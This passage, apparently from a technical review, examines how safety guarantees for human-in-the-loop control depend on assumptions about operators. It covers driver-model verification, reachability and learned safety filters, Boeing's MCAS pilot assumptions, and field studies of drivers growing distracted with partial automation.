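Conformal prediction offers a statistical version of such a check. Suppose the software has recorded 99 earlier prediction errors. A circle around the next predicted position, with a radius equal to the 95th smallest error, will contain the person's true position with probability at least 95 per cent. This requires no assumption about why people move, only that the new error comes from the same source as the old ones, in no special order. A shift in behaviour breaks that condition. Adaptive versions widen the circle after a miss and can restore the intended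 coverage on average over a long run, but they too can react only after misses.

In *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025), the assistance doesn't predict the driver's intentions. A learned function estimates whether the car could still stay safe after a command, and if not, the software changes the command as little as possible. In a racing-simulator study with 83 participants, this improved safety and satisfaction compared with no assistance, without reducing the drivers' sense of control. The method doesn't rely on a driver's habits staying the same, but an error in the learned function can invalidate it.

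## Car drivers and guarantees that cover a range of behaviour

A car travels 27 m per second at 60 miles per hour, so a check that needs several observations comes late. A designer can instead allow for a range of behaviour before anyone drives. Driving studies have allowed for ranges of very different widths, from small errors in one person's recorded habits to any possible command.

### Intervals in place of single probabilities

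In *Data-Driven Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Human Driver Behavior* (2014), Sadigh, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues calculated how likely individual drivers are to leave the road when attentive and when using a phone. Their model is a Markov chain in which each transition probability can take any value in a set, such as the range from 9 to 11 per cent.

The data came from people driving four courses in a car simulator while an app prompted them to take calls or send texts. The software recorded the steering angle every 30 milliseconds, and a camera tracked the driver's wrists, elbows and shoulders. The software grouped similar stretches of road into 50 clusters, then split each cluster into three by the driver's posture. For each of these 150 clusters, it collected the steering angles over the next 1.2 seconds and computed whether each path would end in the right lane, in the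 left lane or off the road. The share of paths ending in each place became a transition probability.

A made-up example shows how to find the worst case. Suppose that, of 100 recorded paths from some point on the road, 70 stay in the right lane, 20 end in the left lane and 10 leave the road. A driver in the right lane will later leave the road with probability 0.1, and one in the left lane with probability 0.3. If we treat the recorded frequencies as the true probabilities, the overall probability of leaving the road is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.23.

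But 100 paths don't determine the shares exactly. The usual 95 per cent intervals are 4 to 16 per cent for leaving the road at once, 12 to 28 per cent for the left lane and 61 to 79 per cent for the right. The worst-case calculation starts with the lowest value of each, which add up to 0.77. The remaining 0.23 goes to the most dangerous outcome until that reaches its upper limit, then to the next most dangerous. Leaving the road therefore rises by 0.12 to 0.16, the left lane rises by the other 0.11 to 0.23, and the right lane stays at 0.61. The worst-case probability is then 0.16 + 0.23 × 0.3 + 0.61 × 0.1 = 0.29.

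On a longer road, the later probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3 are worst cases too, so the program repeats this step for every state until the values settle. Sadigh and colleagues used an algorithm from *Polynomial-Time Verification of PCTL Properties of MDPs with Convex Uncertainties* by Puggelli, Li and colleagues. The algorithm also handles convex sets of other shapes. The result still holds if the driver's behaviour shifts between visits to a state, as long as the probabilities stay within the sets.

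### How much data an interval needs

With 10,000 paths in the same proportions, the intervals in the example would shrink to about one percentage point on either side, and the worst case would be 0.236. *Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (2021) describes a procedure that computes a confidence interval for each unknown transition probability from the observations, then combines these into an interval for the property of interest. The intervals narrow with more observations and widen with a higher confidence level.

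Sadigh and colleagues used a simpler rule, in which the interval for an observed share p at confidence level CL runs from CL × p to (2 − CL) × p. At a confidence level of 95 per cent, an observed share of 10 per cent gives an interval of 9.5 to 10.5 per cent, whether it comes from 20 paths or 20,000. In the example above, this rule gives a worst case of 0.237, which would take about 10,000 paths to justify. Raising the confidence level to 99 per cent makes the interval narrower, whereas in ordinary statistics it would make the interval wider.

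An outcome that never occurs in the recordings gets an interval from 0 to 0, so the model rules it out. But even if none of 100 recorded paths leaves the road, the true rate of leaving the road could be as high as 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

They prefer a second kind of set, which contains all the probabilities that make the recorded outcomes nearly as likely as the observed shares do. This standard statistical method can take the number of observations into account. However, the printed formula has the same reversal, so the set it labels 95 per cent is the one that statisticians would normally label 5 per cent. This fits the reported result that the calculated danger falls as the confidence level rises.

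The test road had a right turn followed by a left turn, with or without an obstacle before the right turn. For three drivers, the program calculated the lowest and highest probability of leaving the road, and of finishing without swerving, without braking or without changing lanes. Distraction and the obstacle both made leaving the road more likely. The drivers' styles also differed; for example, one often ended up in the left lane and another rarely braked. A model that ignored uncertainty gave considerably lower probabilities of leaving the road than models with either kind of uncertainty set. The study doesn't compare any of these predictions with how often the same people left the road on a new drive.

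In this model, a driver's attention stays the same for the whole manoeuvre, so the guarantee doesn't cover someone who picks up a phone between the two turns. A designer could instead assume the more dangerous state of attention at each step of the calculation. The result would cover every pattern of phone use, but it would be at least as pessimistic as the figure for a driver who is distracted throughout.

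### Searching for the smallest dangerous departure

In *Verifying Robustness of Human-Aware Autonomous Cars*, Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia (2019) search for the smallest departure from a learned driver model that would make an autonomous car violate its safety requirement, rather than fixing a range of behaviour in advance. The modelled driver is approximately rational and follows a reward learned from data, much like the operator in the wheelchair papers.

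Such a search matters most when the car's plan depends on the driver's reaction. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, by Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, the car merges in front of a human driver because its model predicts that the driver will brake. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes this kind of planning as a leader–follower game, in which the car acts first and the driver responds. The aim is to influence people towards safer outcomes, but the merge is safe only if the driver brakes.

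Suppose that, under the learned reward, braking at once is worth 10 to the driver, braking a second later 9.6, braking two seconds later 9.2 and not braking 7. The cars collide in the last two cases. A driver must therefore give up at least 0.8 of reward to cause a collision, so the merge is safe with any driver who gives up less. This guarantee doesn't depend on an estimate of how often people brake late, but the search must cover all the driver's options, because an incomplete search could miss a collision.

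Someone still has to decide whether a margin of 0.8 is large enough. If the rewards are on the scale of the noisily rational model with β = 1, an option whose reward is 0.8 below that of the best option is e^−0.8, or 45 per cent, as likely to be chosen, so the margin is poor. With a margin of 5, it would be 0.7 per cent as likely. But this conversion reintroduces the learned probabilities, which the search did not use.

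A large margin can also be misleading, because the reward measures how bad a mistake is for the driver, not how common it is. In the example, the reward for not braking is 3 lower than the reward for braking at once, so the model makes not braking 5 per cent as likely. For a driver who is reading a message, not braking may be the most likely response.

### A game against a simulated driver

Recorded driving contains few near-collisions, and researchers can't ask volunteers to produce more on a public road. They can put a simulated driver in any situation as often as they like. In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, a driver simulated with the cognitive architecture ACT-R follows another car on a single-lane road. The simulated driver observes the time headway h, which is the gap to the car in front divided by the driver's own speed, and adjusts the acceleration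 by

k₁ · (change in h) + k₂ · (h − preferred h) · (time step).

The learning algorithm L* then feeds the simulation many sequences of headways and records the responses. If the responses after two sequences would be the same whatever headways came next, the algorithm treats the sequences as leading to the same state. For example, the driver brakes with an acceleration of −3 when the headway drops from level 2 to level 1, but the acceleration is 0 when level 1 is the first level the driver sees, so the model needs a different state for each situation. If the learned model and the simulation respond differently to a random test sequence, the algorithm adds detail to the model. With four headway levels, the learned model had 13 states and 52 transitions.

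The model checker UPPAAL then solved a game between the automatic controller and everything outside its control, including the driver, the car in front and errors in the perceived headway. The controller wins if the following car never passes the position of the car in front before reaching its destination. Under the winning strategy, the controller accepts the driver's acceleration while the headway and the time to collision are long enough, gives a hint when either becomes short, and forces the car to brake when either becomes critical.

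This requirement is weaker than it sounds, because a car can meet it by keeping a gap of a few centimetres or by stopping for good. The published simulation trace contains entries that don't fit the description. In one, the controller takes no action and the driver chooses an acceleration of −2, but the car accelerates at 1. The columns may come from different time steps.

Using a simulated person makes the model less realistic. The learned model is also deterministic, so the same sequence of headways always produces the same response, although ACT-R itself allows for random variation. The model does not cover a real driver who glances in the mirror and brakes half a second later. The game covers the worst case over sensor errors, but it allows the driver only one response to each sequence of headways. Without probabilities, it is also impossible to calculate how often a particular person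 would need help.

Testing the controller against the full ACT-R simulation could reveal behaviour that the model leaves out, but the driving study didn't refine its model this way. The study also didn't involve real drivers.

The earlier *Correct-by-Construction Advanced Driver Assistance Systems based on a Cognitive Architecture* (2019) keeps the probabilities by converting an ACT-R driver model into a Markov chain, which PRISM can check. To keep the number of states manageable, the method reduces seven variables to five and records only the car's lane, not its exact position across the road. It gives a designer a probability of violating the requirement, but this is calculated for the simulated driver and may differ for a real one.

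### Parking a car remotely without knowing where the operator wants to go

A controller that can change every command before the car carries it out may not need a fitted model of the operator. Gao, Jiang and colleagues tested this in *Reachability-based Human-in-the-Loop Control with Uncertain Specifications*, using a small robotic car at KTH in Stockholm. An operator sat at a desk with a steering wheel and pedals, watched the view from the car's camera, and parked the car in either a narrow or a broad space with four obstacles nearby.

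The safety calculation, called reachability analysis, works backwards from each parking space. It first finds every position from which some command brings the car into the space in one step, despite any disturbance within a fixed bound. It then finds the positions from which some command brings the car to one of those, and repeats this step, excluding obstacles throughout. The car can still park from any position in the resulting set. A command is allowed if it keeps the car in this set under every such disturbance.

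Suppose a wall is 5 cm ahead, each command lasts 0.2 seconds, and the disturbance can move the car up to 1 cm further. The operator may then drive forwards at up to 0.2 m/s. At 0.3 m/s, the car could travel 7 cm and hit the wall. This limit depends on the car and the wall, so it is the same for careful and reckless operators.

The controller carries out any command that leaves at least one of the two parking tasks possible. If a command would rule out both, the controller replaces it with a nearby allowed one, and the operator's preference matters only then. The controller divides the size of each possible correction by its belief in the corresponding parking space, meaning the probability it assigns to that space, and chooses the correction with the lowest result. With beliefs of 75 per cent in the broad space and 25 per cent in the narrow one, a correction of 0.06 towards the broad space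 counts as 0.08 and one of 0.03 towards the narrow space counts as 0.12, so the controller makes the larger correction.

The belief is a fairly crude estimate of what the operator wants. When a command fits both spaces, the update raises the probability of the one with more allowed commands. If the broad space has three times as many, two such commands raise its probability from 50 to 90 per cent, even though the operator has shown no preference. In the experiment, the beliefs swung back and forth for over a second as the sets of allowed commands changed size. A wrong belief can make the operator lose the preferred space, but it can't cause a collision, because the controller considers only allowed commands.

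Gao and colleagues report one run, in which the operator parked in the broad space without the car touching anything, and the controller corrected some of the operator's commands. They prove that if both tasks are possible at the start, at least one will remain possible throughout. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the car ever parks, because the task stays possible indefinitely if the operator lets the car idle.

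The theorem also requires the car's movements to stay within the assumed disturbance. The controller ran at the operator's desk, so even corrected commands had to cross a mobile network to reach the car. A long enough delay could break the guarantee even if the operator did nothing unusual. The controller handles only two tasks, so someone who wanted to leave the car park would be safe but unable to leave.

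### A safety filter for racing drivers

Exact reachability calculations suit a small model like the parking car's. According to Oh and colleagues, even the best grid-based methods typically handle at most six continuous variables, whereas their racing filter uses 133 numbers to describe the car, the track and the nearest opponent. They therefore trained a neural network to estimate the result, using more than three weeks of simulated driving that included sensible, random and deliberately dangerous commands.

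For a command u in situation x, the network estimates a safety margin Q(x, u). This is the smallest distance to the edge of the track or to the opponent that would occur if the car drove as safely as possible from then on. V(x) is the margin after the best available command. A conventional filter does nothing until V reaches zero and then takes over completely. The new filter instead requires

Q(x, u) ≥ 0.7 · V(x)

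at every step. If the best available margin is 2 m, the driver may choose any command that keeps at least 1.4 m attainable. At the next step, the limit may be 0.98 m. The driver can thus use up the margin gradually but, if the estimates are exact, never all of it. When a command breaks the rule, the filter looks for a similar one that doesn't.

Because the estimates are not exact, the driver lost some control. When the researchers searched all possible commands for the one closest to the driver's, the results were not safe enough. They therefore limited the search to 2,000 mixtures of the driver's command and the safest command the software had learned. The filter makes the smallest correction toward that safest command, although a smaller correction in another direction might have been enough.

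In the user study, 29 people drove with the new filter, 29 with the conventional one and 25 with none. Everyone drove for five minutes without assistance, then ten minutes in their assigned condition, then another five unassisted. The researchers told all participants that they might receive assistance in the middle session, so that expecting help would affect the three groups equally. They counted how often cars left the track or collided, and measured how much each filter changed the drivers' steering, throttle and brake commands. After each session, participants rated their confidence, control, smoothness and satisfaction on five-point scales.

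Drivers with the new filter had almost no failures, and left the track significantly less often than those without a filter. They also had fewer collisions, but that difference was not statistically significant. The two filters affected the drivers' control differently:

| | New filter | Conventional filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of driving time with an intervention | 30.3% | 19.7% |
| Average size of the change | 0.184 | 0.305 |

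Drivers with the new filter felt significantly more in control than those with the conventional filter, even though the new filter intervened more often. Its interventions were less forceful.

Drivers without a filter gave the highest ratings for control, but not significantly higher than drivers with the new filter. The claim that the filter preserves the sense of control is based on this result, but with fewer than 30 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate loss. Lap times in the final unassisted session got worse in both assisted groups but improved in the group without a filter, which hints at over-reliance. These differences were not significant either, and a 20-minute study is too short to show much about how drivers adapt over months.

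The filter depends on the conditions in which the network learned. Oh and colleagues trained and tested it on one circuit, with one model of car, in ideal weather. They didn't formally verify the learned function, so the near absence of failures is only an experimental result.

### What each guarantee covers

| Method | What the result covers | What the driver keeps | What can still break it |
|---|---|---|---|
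| Sets of probabilities | Drivers whose probabilities stay within the sets | Full control, since the study only makes predictions | A change in attention, or behaviour missing from the recording |
| Smallest dangerous departure | Drivers who give up less reward than the margin | Full control, since the method tests another car's controller | Distraction or a misjudgement with a large cost in reward |
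| Game against a simulated driver | The simulated responses, with sensor errors | Full control until the headway or time to collision becomes critical | Any other response, such as later braking |
| Reachability for parking | Any command | Every command that leaves a parking task possible | Network delay or a larger disturbance than assumed |
| Learned racing filter | Any command, as far as the network is accurate | Most commands, with frequent small changes | An unfamiliar track, car or opponent, or an error in the network |

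The last two methods cover a tired, distracted or hostile driver without any data about that driver, because the controller sets the final command. The controller cannot do this for other cars, so it still needs a model of the people driving them. Oh and colleagues trained their filter with opponents that drive normally, because overtaking would have been impossible if they had assumed that an opponent might swerve into the car at any moment. The filter therefore covers any behaviour by its own driver, but not any behaviour by the opponent.

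### The argument over learned probabilities

Learning what people are likely to do is useful because it lets a system interfere less. Driggs-Campbell, Dong and colleagues (2017), in *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets*, give minimally invasive safety systems as a reason for predicting drivers' behaviour. Predicting people's likely behaviour doubled the permissible operator weight in the five-state example and greatly reduced needless overrides in Tian and colleagues' roundabout example.

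Drivers felt largely in control with the racing filter even though it had no model of their habits, which weakens this argument for cases where the controller can correct the driver directly. But the filter had a learned model of the track and could wait to intervene until a command reduced the safety margin too quickly. A wheelchair that slips in three moves out of ten, next to a cleaner that moves at random, may have no command that is certain to be safe. The designer then has to work with probabilities, which depend partly on the operator's choices.

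The argument against using learned probabilities is that they are least reliable for rare events, which cause most of the harm. *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* (2021) tested common models of uncertainty on drone recordings of traffic on German motorways. At the thresholds the paper considers critical for safety, a probability of one in 100 million or less, these models failed to capture how people drive.

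A model can fit ordinary driving and still be badly wrong about rare events. Suppose a driver's sideways error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The chance of drifting more than 56 cm to the right at a given moment is then about one in 100 million. Now suppose the driver is distracted for one moment in a hundred, and the standard deviation then rises to 30 cm. The overall chance becomes about three in 10,000, which is 30,000 times as high, although 99 per cent of the driving looks the same. Confirming from data alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is no higher than one in 100 million would take about 300 million independent observations without a single such drift.

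How serious this is depends on the requirement. The wheelchair must arrive safely with probability 0.7, and an error of one in a thousand in estimating some rare action hardly affects that figure. A car on a motorway needs a limit that doesn't depend on estimating rare human errors. Learned preferences can still help choose among commands within that limit, as the beliefs about parking spaces did at KTH.

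## Pilots and drivers who did not act as designers assumed

Boeing assumed that airline pilots would respond to a fault in a certain way and tested this in a simulator. Makers of driver-assistance systems expect drivers to keep watching the road. None of the systems in this section used an operator model learned by IRL, but how pilots and drivers behaved in service still tests the wheelchair theorem's premise that operators continue to behave as they did when measured.

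### How Boeing expected pilots to respond

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which tend to push the nose up further when the aircraft already meets the air at a steep angle. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which lowers the nose by moving the stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail. After two fatal crashes, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how Boeing had assessed the software's risks. According to its report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS acted only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, and a high reading from one angle sensor was enough to trigger it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS moved the stabiliser again if the sensor still showed a steep angle five seconds later.

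Boeing's safety assessment considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. In line with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), it assumed that:

- pilots readily recognise the unwanted movement and can counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure
- this takes no exceptional skill or strength
- pilots immediately act to relieve the extra force on the controls
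- trained crews follow the emergency procedures they have memorised.

In the terms used for the wheelchair, Boeing assumed a deterministic operator strategy that always picks the right action. It therefore rated unintended MCAS activation as a "major" hazard, which ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating determined which safety requirements the systems behind MCAS had to meet.

Boeing had pilots test the hazard in an engineering simulator, which moved the stabiliser as MCAS would. They could see the trim wheel turn, feel the control column get heavier and notice the nose drop. But the tests did not simulate any cause for the movement, so the pilots did not have to deal with the other effects of a faulty angle sensor. These include the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagree.

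### Three flights with a faulty sensor

All these warnings appeared on three real flights. On the first, a Lion Air crew noticed that the aircraft kept trimming itself nose-down, and the captain disconnected the electric trim with two cut-out switches. When he reconnected it, the problem came back almost at once, so he disconnected it again. The crew worked through three checklists and landed safely.

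On the aircraft's next flight, on 29 October 2018, a different crew faced more than 20 automatic nose-down movements in six minutes. The pilots countered these with the trim switches, but did not fully counter the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew discussed the cut-out switches and, according to the flight data, probably used them after the second automatic movement. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the control column. From the data, the electric trim appears to have been on again about half a minute before impact. MCAS then moved the stabiliser once more, and all 157 people on board died.

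The crews responded differently on each flight, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB concluded that the assessment had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts affect pilots. Such alerts add to their workload and make it harder to tell which procedure comes first. The report compares the crashes with the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when a series of failure messages did not help the crew identify the problem.

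Boeing had in effect measured the pilots' strategy in one state and applied it to another. Even if every pilot had responded correctly when only the stabiliser moved, that would not have shown how they respond with the stick shaker active and the instruments disagreeing. But three flights are too few to show how much of the difference came from the alerts. The NTSB based its findings on preliminary accident reports and notes that design, training and the pilots' earlier experience can also affect a response.

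### What the NTSB recommended and what changed

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. Under two of them, the FAA would require Boeing and the makers of other airliners certified in the US to consider all the alerts that can accompany a fault wherever they have assumed that pilots will respond immediately and correctly, and to change the design, procedures or training where necessary. Under a third, the FAA would alert regulators abroad. Two more call for methods to test assumptions about pilots and for rules that make manufacturers use them. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already found in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The last two concern cockpit tools that show crews which action is most urgent.

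The FAA had first tried to change what pilots did. In November 2018, after the Lion Air crash, it ordered an addition to the flight manual that described the effects of a faulty sensor and told pilots to leave the cut-out switches off for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crash happened four months later. The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020 with new MCAS software. The software compares both sensors and acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, so safety now depends less on how quickly a crew finds the right procedure.

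### Four weeks with a car that steers

In cars with partial automation, the software steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied how drivers' attention changes as they get used to the automation.

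In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) report on 29 people from the Boston area who each drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had adaptive cruise control, which controls only speed and distance, and Pilot Assist, which also steers. Cameras recorded when drivers had both hands off the wheel or did something else that needed their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming. The analysis covers about 139 hours on motorway-type roads. Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups by software version.

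The table shows the share of driving time that each group spent on such distracting activities.

| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

In the first two weeks, groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, perhaps because they didn't yet trust it. In the next two weeks, they were more than three times as distracted with it as before. A designer who had measured these groups only in the first two weeks would have concluded that Pilot Assist makes drivers more attentive. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start and changed little.

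The evidence for this increase is weaker than it appears from the percentages. Group B used Pilot Assist for only 0.6 hours in the second fortnight, so its 24.7 per cent amounts to about nine minutes. The increase was statistically significant for group B but not for group A. Group A's drivers also took both hands off the wheel more often with Pilot Assist, 6.2 per cent of the time compared with 0.5 per cent at first, while group B's drivers almost never did.

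IIHS has reported the hands-off result against different baselines. According to the correction notice on its *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month as at the beginning. In the 2024 paper, the corresponding figure of 17.4 compares the odds with those in manual driving during the same weeks. Compared with the first two weeks, the odds rose by a factor of 9.55 (95 per cent interval 2.7 to 33).

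### Drivers who learned the timing of reminders

Many cars remind inattentive drivers to take the wheel, and drivers can adapt to these reminders too. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, and together they covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on.

Autopilot used small turning forces on the steering wheel as a sign that the driver was holding it. If it detected none, it displayed a message and a flashing light. If the driver still did not respond, it added sounds, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

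| | Week 1 | Week 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reminders only, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 | +26% |
| Escalated warnings, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 | −64% |

The drivers learned how long they could ignore the road before the warnings escalated, although the reminders worked very well if judged by escalated warnings alone. In the periods around first reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth. Drivers also looked away from the road more and did more things unrelated to driving. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that drivers took their hands off the wheel again sooner after a reminder the longer they had used the system.

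The reminders trained people to nudge the wheel, which they could do without paying attention. In about half of all cases, drivers already had a hand on the wheel when the reminder came, and in 3 per cent they stopped the reminder with another part of the body, such as a knee. Drivers also differed a great deal, and one accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. The researchers analysed behaviour only around reminders, so the study doesn't show how attentive drivers were during the rest of the drive.

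### Findings that complicate the picture

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023) found that drivers took on more secondary tasks over time, but the increase did not depend on whether they were using automation. The foundation suggests that drivers may have become more comfortable with multitasking in the research vehicles.

Participants in the Volvo study also drove manually in the same weeks, so their distraction with and without Pilot Assist can be compared. In group A, distraction rose by 13.1 percentage points with Pilot Assist and by 4.7 without it. In group B, it rose by 17.3 points with Pilot Assist and fell by 3.2 without it. In group C, it rose slightly more in manual driving. The results from groups A and B suggest that Pilot Assist had an effect beyond familiarity with the car, but those from group C do not. Drivers also chose when to switch Pilot Assist on, and if they did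 so on easy stretches of road, some of the difference is due to the road.

Less automation seems to have affected drivers' attention less. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, found that drivers using only adaptive cruise control were about as attentive as when driving manually, or more attentive. The larger 2024 study found small changes in attention in both directions.

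The newest publications do not settle the question. Both IIHS studies appeared in journals in 2025, but the Volvo study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, uses data from 2016 to 2019, and the software in the Tesla study dates from 2021 and 2022. *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?* (Klauer, Dunn and colleagues, 2026) again found that, in everyday driving, people tend to shift their attention away from driving when partial automation is on. But drivers who were new to partial automation took longer over tasks on the centre screen or instrument panel than experienced ones, so experience does not make every kind of distraction worse.

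More distraction may also not mean more crashes. Reagan and colleagues point out that, all else being equal, eating at the wheel should be safer when the car keeps its lane and its distance from the car ahead than when it doesn't. It is still unclear whether this benefit outweighs the harm from drivers paying less attention. To calculate a crash probability, a designer would also need to know how often distracted drivers brake or steer in time, which these studies did not measure.

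### A robot arm that tests whether its user will follow

Drivers in a field study choose their own roads and decide when to use the automation, whereas an experiment can keep the task the same and change only the assistance. Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) did this in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, with a robot arm that people steered with a joystick. The robot used the joystick input as a sign of what the user wanted and then selected the arm's movement, instead of following the joystick directly.

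The robot represents a user's willingness to follow it as a number α, called adaptability. If the robot moves towards a different goal from the user's, the user switches to the robot's goal with probability α at each step and otherwise keeps their own. α ranges from 0, for a user who never switches, to 1, for a user who switches at once. The model also assumes that users respond only to the robot's latest action.

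The robot doesn't know α, so it considers five values (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) and updates their probabilities as it observes the user. Suppose it starts with all five equally likely and moves towards the right-hand bottle, but the user clearly keeps steering left. The user does this with probability 1 − α, so the probability that α = 0 rises from 20 to 40 per cent and the probability that α = 1 drops to zero. The average estimate of α falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and to about 0.17 if the user steers left again.

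The robot earns 11 points for reaching the better goal and 10 for reaching the other, but it loses 0.32 points for each step of open disagreement. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, it loses slightly less than the extra point over three steps of disagreement and more over four. The robot therefore persists with users who seem likely to switch soon and gives way to stubborn ones.

Fifty-one people used the arm to clear two bottles from a table, three times each. Each participant chose which bottle to take first, and the researchers then set the other as the better goal. They compared three versions of the robot, each with a separate group. One version always went for the better bottle, one helped with whatever the user wanted, and one used the adaptability model.

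With the adaptability model, 12 of 16 participants switched to the other bottle in at least one trial, and 9 of them did so in the last trial. With the robot that simply helped, only 2 of 17 switched. The researchers had told both groups that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their commands, so the instructions don't explain the difference.

Participants rated their trust in the adaptive robot at 3.94 out of 5 on average, significantly higher than their trust in the robot that ignored their wishes. The rating was not significantly lower than for the robot that always helped, but with groups this small, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports similar performance gains, with comparable trust, for tasks in which people and robots handle objects together or move around each other.

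Following the robot was correct in this experiment because the researchers had decided which bottle was better. People might follow a mistaken robot just as readily. The model also treats α as fixed during the task, so it doesn't cover someone whose willingness to follow the robot changes over several months. But the experiment shows that a log recorded with one kind of assistance can be a poor basis for predicting how people behave with another. A designer who had watched only the helpful robot would have expected about one user in eight to change goals, but three in four did with the other kind of assistance.

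### Three kinds of behaviour shift

In these cases, behaviour changed because people met a new situation, gained experience, or responded to the assistance. These causes can occur together, but each requires different data.

The pilots faced a combination of alerts that the simulator tests had left out. Refitting the operator model helps in such a case if someone has recorded people in that situation. Collecting those recordings in service would mean waiting for accidents, so designers have to stage the situation in a simulator. To know that it can occur, they must also trace each fault through to everything the operator will see and feel.

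**Gradual change with use.** The AAA Foundation's drivers did more secondary tasks as they got used to their cars, with or without automation. Refitting on recent data also helps here if behaviour changes little between fits. In groups A and B, distraction more than tripled from one fortnight to the next, so a model refitted once a year would be out of date within weeks. If the change follows a known pattern, the model can include experience in the state, as the surveillance model does with fatigue.

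**Response to the assistance.** The Tesla drivers learned the timing of the reminders, and most users of the adaptive robot arm changed their goal because the robot resisted. Even a long log recorded without assistance can't show how people will respond to it. Suppose two wheelchair users steer identically without help, but when the chair starts avoiding obstacles, one user stops looking out for the cleaner while the other keeps watching it. IRL fits the same strategy to both users' unassisted logs, and that strategy is wrong for at least one of them once the chair helps. A check during use, like the drone's, might detect that one user has changed, but it wouldn't show why.

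Refitting on assisted trips helps only partly, because the designer then computes new assistance and the user may respond to that too. In the five-state example, for instance, with an operator weight of 0.5, the controller took the riskier action with probability 0.083, which kept the probability of the bad state at 0.21. Suppose the operator grows careless as the controller becomes more careful, so that the operator's probability of taking the riskier action rises by one percentage point for every 10 points by which the controller's is below 50 per cent.

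The operator then takes the riskier action 54.2 per cent of the time instead of 50, and the probability of the bad state rises to 0.214. The designer refits the model and lowers the controller's probability to 0.041. The operator responds again, but only slightly, and the probability of the bad state is 0.2104. Further rounds bring it as close to 0.21 as the designer likes.

If the operator's response is three times as strong, the first round raises the operator's probability of the riskier action to 62.5 per cent. At a weight of 0.5, the operator's commands alone then produce that action 31.3 per cent of the time, more than the 29.1 per cent the specification allows. No controller can correct this at the same weight, so the designer has to give the operator's commands less weight, and the operator may respond to that too.

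How the assistance responds when the driver steers may also matter. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes a survey of drivers whose cars either switch off the automatic steering when the driver steers or let both steer together. Drivers used to the first kind said they were less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in difficult situations. This favours blending over switching, but the evidence is only what drivers say they would do, and people who buy different cars may differ in other ways.

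A designer who wants to measure how people respond to assistance has to vary it on purpose, for example by choosing its strength at random for each trip and comparing the commands people then give. The Volvo software updates changed the assistance partway through the study, but the researchers also changed how they recruited and trained the last group. Reagan and colleagues therefore can't say whether the new software caused group C's high level of distraction.
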